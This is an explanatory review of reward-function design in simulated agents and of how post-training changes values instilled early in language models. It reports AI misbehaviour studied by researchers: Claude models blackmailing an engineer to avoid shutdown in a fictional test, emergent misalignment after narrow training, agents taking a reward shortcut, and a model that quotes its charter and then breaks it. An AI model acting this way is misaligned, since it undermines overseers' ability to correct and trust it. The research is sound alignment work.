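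The Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896, is the process by which a learned behaviour becomes inherited. It does not require parents to pass on what they have learned. In the best-known demonstration, *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan imagined an organism whose brain has 20 possible connections and is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Each connection has one gene, which makes it present, makes it absent, or leaves it for the organism to set.

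An organism without switches has about one chance in a million of having the right settings, and nearly right settings give it no advantage. An organism with switches tries random settings, up to 1,000 times in its life, and stops if it finds the right ones. Its expected number of offspring is proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials it has left when it succeeds. The table gives averages calculated from this rule for organisms whose other genes are all correct.

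| Switches left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 2 | nearly 100% | 19.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 |

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, every set of genes except the perfect one would have a fitness of 1 without learning. Learning makes fitness rise gradually toward the perfect set, so selection can favor partial progress. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Only the populations that learned found the solution.

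Replacing the last five switches with correct genes raises fitness by only about 3%, so selection for these final changes is weak, and Hinton and Nowlan found that some settings stayed learned. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original simulation therefore showed the spread of an ability to learn, but not a learned behaviour becoming fixed in the genes, which their own simulations did show. The effect also needs a target that stays the same for many generations, because genes change too slowly to follow a moving one.

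Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that the Baldwin effect can't start until the organism is able to recognise the right settings when it finds them. Lorenz had argued in 1965 that a standard of success must come before learning, and their simulation implicitly depends on one. Hinton and Nowlan add that some inborn traits may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to reach by learning. A species can thus lose an objective once the trait it led animals to learn becomes inborn. Waddington's genetic assimilation is a similar process that involves development instead of learning.

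### Why the best reward is usually not fitness

If evolution could give an animal any reward function, the obvious choice might seem to be one that rewards leaving descendants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed why a different one usually works better. They defined the optimal reward function for a given learner as

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the whole history of a life spent learning under r, F(h) is the fitness that life earns, and E is the average over the environments in which the learner might find itself. Fitness appears only in the choice of r. The learner never sees it.

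The hungry-thirsty world is a grid of 36 cells, divided by walls with gaps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from one life to the next. Eating makes the agent not hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at every step.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on agents that each lived for 75,000 steps. Each function assigned one reward to each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the best function they found.

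| State | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty. This penalty helps because the agent keeps a table of how good each action is in each state, and updates one entry at a time from the reward and the value of the next state. If only food is rewarding and water is ten steps away from it, the value of eating moves back along the route by about one step per trip, so the agent has to make many trips before it learns that drinking is worthwhile. With the penalty, its reward improves from −0.05 to −0.01 as soon as it drinks.

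Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. Performance peaked with a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, the agent stayed hydrated but spent too little time eating.

The reward function was the same wherever the food and water were, and each agent learned the route between them. On this account, evolution captures what is constant across lives, and each agent learns what is constant only within its own. In terms of their reward function, these agents want water for its own sake, although water contributes to their fitness only by enabling them to eat.

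Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a more extreme case in a longer paper from the following year, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. An agent searched three corridors for a worm it could see only when it reached it, and each time it ate one, another appeared somewhere else. The agent planned using a model of the world that could not represent where it had already looked. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating caught about 1 worm on average, because the faulty model led them to keep returning to places where they had once found food. Agents that moved at random caught about 61, and agents rewarded both for eating and for doing things they had not done recently caught about 409.

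By definition, the optimal reward function does at least as well as any fitness-based one among the candidates. The experiments show that it can do far better, and that this advantage comes from the learner's limitations. With enough time and a full view of its surroundings, an agent rewarded only for eating would learn to eat as often as possible. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion about people. They argued that we evolved to care about food and sex because we don't fully understand how the world works. If we did, it would have been best for us to evolve to care only about our number of descendants.

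### A reward function suited to one learner

If a reward function makes up for a learner's weaknesses, the best reward function should change when those weaknesses change. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with an agent that could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An agent that did not plan acted randomly, and no reward function could help it. An added reward for actions not tried recently helped a great deal at intermediate depths. The benefit vanished at a depth of eight steps, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

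The same reward function can also become a handicap when circumstances change. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) describes a grid world where an agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to its designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn, because the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward function for agents with different lifespans.

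For lives between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best function strongly rewarded eating worms and strongly punished eating fish, the reverse of what the designer wanted in the long run. The agent didn't have enough time to benefit from learning to fish, so it did better if the function discouraged it from trying. At 26,000 steps, the best function instead rewarded eating fish and punished eating worms. When Sorg ran agents with each function for longer, the one built for the shorter life kept eating worms at a steady rate, and the one built for the longer life overtook it. The switch came at a longer lifespan for agents that made more random moves, because they were worse at carrying a worm without eating it.

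This is a problem for a plan like LeCun's, in which the intrinsic cost never changes but the world model keeps improving. The machine starts as a poor planner but may be an excellent one years later, with the same cost module. A cost term that usefully keeps it away from something hard at first could still keep it away once it has the skill to handle it. This differs from goal misgeneralization because the learner may be pursuing exactly what the reward function rewards, even though that function no longer suits it.

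Some reward functions do carry over to new environments. Sorg and colleagues built one world with a dark room in which the agent lost track of its position, and another with a fan that blew it off course. In both, the best reward function discouraged the agent from entering places where its predictions kept failing. In the windy world, an agent using the function tuned for the dark room ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for the function tuned there and 0.034 for an agent rewarded only for eating. The function carried over because it depended on the agent's failed predictions, which occurred in both worlds, rather than on rooms or fans.

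Another option is to adjust the reward function during the agent's life. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method for doing this according to how well the agent is serving its designer's goal. This keeps the function suited to the learner, but the system must be able to measure how well that goal is being met as it runs, and nobody knows how to do that for human welfare.

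### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments use stronger learners and more systematic searches. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents four simple needs, which they relieved by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door or box. With h_k as the level of each need and w_k as its weight, the total drive was

V = Σ w_k h_k²

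and the agent's reward at each step was the fall in V, added to a reward for solving the task. A search chose the weights, how much each event relieved its need and how fast the need returned, which made twelve numbers in all. The agents had to find keys and unlock doors in small grid worlds.

The selected drives helped agents on a harder puzzle that was not used in the search. Agents with these drives did better than both agents rewarded only for the task and agents given a standard novelty bonus, but they solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents given a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand to recognise the key and the locked door solved it in all 20.

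Metoyer then trained new agents with the same drives in one of the original worlds, but added an action that set every need to zero. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, lower than for agents with no drives at all. Using the new action at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.64, the most the drives can give over the whole episode, so picking up the key afterwards adds almost nothing. This explains much of the drop. The drives and the learning method were unchanged, so adding one action was enough to change what the agents learned to do. The search could not have guarded against this because no agent in it had ever had that action.

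A search can also favor a reward function that scored well by chance. The three best reward functions from Metoyer's main search all scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower when he retested them with new random seeds. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system in which language models write the reward functions, and its results varied so much that finding a good one took about ten runs.

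In most such work, a reward function's survival depends on a task chosen by the designer. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, removed the task. Language models at Google DeepMind wrote reward functions as short programs, and each program trained its own agent. A program survived if its agent scored higher on it than every other agent in the population and an agent acting at random. In four simple environments, this produced more varied behaviour than two simpler methods of generating rewards. On ten new tasks in a card game, a controller that chose among the evolved agents also did better after 10,000 practice games than an agent trained from scratch did after 20,000. But this kind of selection favours objectives that are distinctive and easy to learn, whether or not they are good for anyone.

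Inherited learning can also conflict with the good of the population. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), each individual is born with a table of action values that it updates from experience. Dividing can bring an immediate reward and so become a habit, even where repeated division harms the ecology. As a possible remedy, *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes bringing the reward closer to fitness by rewarding agents for each living individual that shares their genes, in proportion to how many they share. It describes planned experiments to test this. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that a limited learner may struggle to learn from such a distant reward.

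### From grid worlds to machines

Most of these simulated worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose them to make a point. Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. Singh and colleagues selected which features a reward function could use, so their search could discover the value of a thirst penalty only because they had included thirst as a feature. The exact numbers are therefore weak evidence about animals or large AI systems.

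The simulations are more convincing as counterexamples. Even in a grid of 36 cells, the best reward function can differ from a direct statement of the designer's goal, and a function that works well now can stop working for a better learner. Larger worlds have more hidden shortcuts, and stronger learners are better at finding them, so we have little reason to expect the problem to shrink with scale. However, better learners also need less help from tuned rewards, which might let designers use simpler functions that are closer to what they want.

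In nearly all these experiments, the researchers also decided in advance that the inherited function would stay the same for life, so the results cannot show that a fixed function would have evolved. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses evolution to search for how the balance between curiosity and task reward should change during training. Animals' drives, such as a mother rat's attraction to her pups, also change over a lifetime.

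## What later training does to values instilled early in language models

The simulated agents inherited a reward function that their own learning could not alter. A language model has no counterpart to that or to LeCun's unchangeable cost module. Its early dispositions are stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and later training changes those same weights. Experiments on language models can therefore test how well the effects of early experience survive later experience, which is closer to imprinting or canalization, but they can't test whether a hardwired objective would last.

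Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of text. It acquires most of its knowledge this way, but it will continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's advice. Some developers add midtraining, in which the model reads selected documents near the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to make the model behave like an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training.

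The score in reinforcement learning comes from outside the model, often from a reward model, which is a second language model that has learned to imitate people's judgements. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models and found that they carry over biases from the pretrained models they started from. The reward function in these cases is therefore partly a product of earlier learning.

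### Drift back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to slip back towards their pretrained behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. The second direction gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the error may have been lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

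Ji and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on negative reviews. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started out the most positive, but they lost that tone fastest and ended up less positive than the others. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained state. Training on safe and unsafe conversations gave the same pattern.

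Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where a stiffer spring stretches less under the same force. In their version

F ∝ |D_i| × Δ_i

where |D_i| is the size of dataset i, Δ_i is how far further training moves the model away from that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, a disturbance moves the model 1,000 times further from what it learned in fine-tuning.

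The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, so it does not depend on the order of training. On this account, pretrained behaviour lasts because the model was trained on so much of it, not because it came first. In imprinting, by contrast, the first object keeps an advantage even after long exposure to another.

### Changing what models read about AI

If pretraining matters this much, developers could try changing the text used for it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 500 billion tokens each, and varied what the text said about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of which was something like deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

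| Pretraining text | Bad choices on topics the added documents covered | Bad choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

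In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported testing the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team followed midtraining with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, and left out safety training so that it would not hide any effect. The expected differences remained on Tice and colleagues' own questions but were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI mostly scored alike, and both scored at least as well as a model trained on neither. The three did not differ significantly on average in tasks that involved acting with tools.

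Researchers at Anthropic had more success with different documents. Earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on how AIs behave in the stories it had read. The team trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

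Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons, bad behaviour fell to about 3%. This may be why their documents worked better than the scenarios OpenAI used, but the teams also used different models and tests.

Early documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different descriptions of their intended behaviour, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models came to hold different values. Similarly, what Gottlieb's ducklings heard in the egg affected which calls they could later learn to prefer.

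### The same lessons, early or late

Tice and colleagues found that the timing of the good documents made little difference. When the documents were added only in the last 1% of base training, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout, even though the late version used far fewer of them.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reached a different answer with a more closely matched comparison. They had a language model judge pretraining documents against a set of written values in short first-person comments, then inserted the comments into about a tenth of the documents. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end. Both then had the same post-training.

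The model trained on the comments early ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model and the ordinary model favoured learning and creativity. The early model also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, whereas the late model did no better than one that had never seen the comments. The early and late models were trained on the same amount of material, so the spring equation cannot explain the difference between them.

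For resistance to harmful requests, however, the late comments helped at least as much as the early ones. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened this resistance in every model. It also weakened the models' values, but the early model kept its lead. Mixing in original safety examples, equal to 5% of the new material, restored most of what had been lost.

The early model's advantage in dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers had the same reflective style as the comments. When they were ordinary assistant answers, the values did not show. An early disposition may therefore need certain later experiences to emerge, as a chick's preference for a stuffed fowl needs handling or light.

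### Safety training and the first few tokens

Fine-tuning can produce reliable refusals without changing much of the model's behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of each response. A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase, and even a model without safety training tends to continue such a phrase as a refusal, so training can meet its objective once the model has learned the opening.

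Training can reduce this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages roughly tripled the total effect on unsafe responses in three models, and that the effect extended well past the opening of the response. Models' recognition of harm also extends further into a response than their refusals do. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), activity inside the model distinguished harmful from harmless content more clearly as a response went on. Standard training therefore seems to leave models with a weak connection between recognising harm and acting on it.

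Some trained behaviour is hard to change. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because even legitimate instructions from the business running the model did not easily change certain decisions. Fine-tuning sometimes made those decisions harder to change.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a small change in training could alter a model's behavior on subjects far removed from that training. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and other models on answers containing insecure code. The models then behaved badly when asked general questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control matters most because it shows that the models learned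 from the code's apparent purpose as well as from the code itself.

Other researchers have found the same effect after training on other topics. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction that had represented honesty before this training lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The retrained model therefore still had a usable representation of honesty, although its behaviour no longer reflected it.

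Training a model on a narrow subject can change its behavior far beyond that subject. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that different narrow datasets push models in nearly the same internal direction. They argue that this happens because a broad change in character is easier for training to find than a rule limited to one subject. Earlier training also affects the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterward.

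Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text, but this did not prevent the problem. Training can also change a model broadly while leaving its refusals intact. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned the reactions of a person who felt, for example, worthless. The training only used conversations with a counsellor, but the belief behind these reactions carried over to other settings at 44% to 88% of its original strength. The models still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests.

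### Attempts to make values last

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried to use the same spreading effect to make models more beneficial. The OpenAI team replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 separate tests, this model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. A version that used only conversations about health also improved on tests of cheating in coding tasks and deceptive reasoning. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the improvement disappeared, so it depended on what the training rewarded.

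Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers worsened almost as much as those of a comparison model, but its score on a test of general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. This is promising, though the comparison model had not been through this reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might have made the model harder to change.

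A less encouraging result came in September 2026 from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues). The team invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to routes. They trained some models on documents about following a charter of egalitarian rules, and others on documents about maximising profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the models followed the motive their documents had described.

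| Motive in the midtraining documents | Choices that followed it after ambiguous examples | Choices that followed it when 2% of examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The 164 examples had more influence than 190 million tokens of text. As with the CoinRun agent, most of the training did not distinguish between the two goals, so the few examples that did had a large effect. Developers who notice a bad motive in time might therefore be able to correct it with a few well-chosen examples.

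Talking to the altered charter model would not have revealed the change, because it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. When Baines and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in another version of the experiment, models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. Fine-tuning did not cover two of the charter's seven clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

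### When values form

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models expressed on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly. One Llama model became much more neutral on immigration when trained on real conversations with a chatbot, and most of the shift came in the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained instead on synthetic instructions.

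Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed the opinions less because both answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed in their values, preference training could shift the model's views. The earlier stability was therefore due to the training data rather than to any resistance to change in the model. Even with the standard pairs, one method raised the average support score on climate change by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not a small change.

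An apparent change in a model's values may just be a change in how often it refuses. A project summarised by MATS, a research training programme, traced the values of the open model Olmo and found that most of the change during preference training came from fewer refusals. The longer account, *where do llm values come from*, adds that it is difficult to predict how post-training data will change a model.

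A disposition can also appear stable late in one training stage and then change when the next begins. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) mapped where models give way when a user challenges them. Late in one stage of OLMo-3 7B's training, the correlation between the maps from successive checkpoints was 0.90, but between the end of that stage and the first checkpoint of the next it was 0.09.

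Yet some of a model's internal structure forms very early. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tracked features, the patterns of activity that stand for particular things, and found that they appeared, vanished and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Early training may therefore settle much of what a model can represent, while its habits towards users remain open to change.

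### Sensitive periods without a clock

Early evidence that timing can matter to an artificial learner came from image-recognition networks. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks on blurred pictures before switching to sharp ones, much like removing a child's cataract. If the blur lasted too long, the network never fully recovered. The same blur did less harm later in training. Starting with upside-down pictures left no lasting damage, probably because they contain the same edges and textures as ordinary ones.

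*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found similar periods in much simpler networks and linked them to depth and to competition between sources of information. A small example with invented numbers shows how competition can do this. Suppose that two sources, such as two eyes, carry the same signal. Each passes through two layers, so their contributions to the output are a² and b², and the correct output is 1. The error is

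e = 1 − a² − b²

and training changes a in proportion to a × e, and b in proportion to b × e. Both contributions start at 0.01. If both sources are present throughout, each ends at 0.5.

Now suppose that the second source is missing until the first contributes 0.9. When the second source returns, both weights grow by the same percentage until the error reaches zero, and the first source ends at 0.989 and the second at 0.011. With only one layer, both contributions would grow by the same amount, and the second source would end at 0.055. The learning rule stays the same throughout, but the second source gains little because almost no error is left when it returns.

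This closely resembles Bateson and Horn's model of imprinting, in which the first object takes over the pathway that controls approach behavior, so the resemblance to animals extends to part of the mechanism. But a chick's sensitive period also depends on a thyroid hormone and on age, and networks have neither. Engineers often make the changes to a network smaller as training goes on, which could have a similar effect, but that schedule comes from outside the network.

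Comparing people with models can also help correct claims about people. Children adopted abroad can keep traces of a birth language they no longer speak, possibly because of a biological window for learning language. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that switched abruptly to a second language also kept traces of their first, even though their capacity to learn never changed. Lasting traces alone are therefore not evidence of a biological window, although children may still have one.

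### Results across model sizes

Several of these findings hold in models of different sizes, and some become stronger in larger ones.

| Finding | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More positive fine-tuning leads to a faster fall (Ji and colleagues) | 0.5, 4 and 7 billion | Stronger in larger models, and after more pretraining |
| Early comments beat late ones in dilemmas (Minder and colleagues) | 1.7 and 3 billion | Lead grew from about 4 to 19 points, but the larger model also had more data |
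| Fine-tuning sets expressed opinions (Bhatia and colleagues) | 3 to 8 billion | Held in all four models |
| A few conflicting examples override a motive (Baines and colleagues) | 12, 27 and about 110 billion | Held at all three sizes, while a 4-billion model never picked up the motive |
| Narrow training has broad effects (Betley and others) | 32 and 70 billion, and GPT-4o | Appeared in all three |

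The results conflict on whether early gains survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues' gains lasted, while OpenAI's were clear only on questions close to the documents. Baines and colleagues found that training on text about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that the teams rewarded different things. Rewarding correct mathematics does nothing to maintain honesty, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded honesty directly.

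The evidence also conflicts on whether more thorough training makes a model easier to disturb. Ji and colleagues' film-review models suggest that it does, but Jagadeesh and colleagues' model changed less than the one it was compared with. Minder and colleagues found mixed results. In tests designed to disrupt refusals, models trained with added comments lost more of their resistance to harmful requests than ordinary models did, but those trained on the comments early still did better on values. Later training may affect refusals and values differently, but that evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters.

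Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and Baines and colleagues did the same in most conditions, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI used models much closer to those the public uses, but outside researchers cannot repeat them without access to the companies' unreleased base models.
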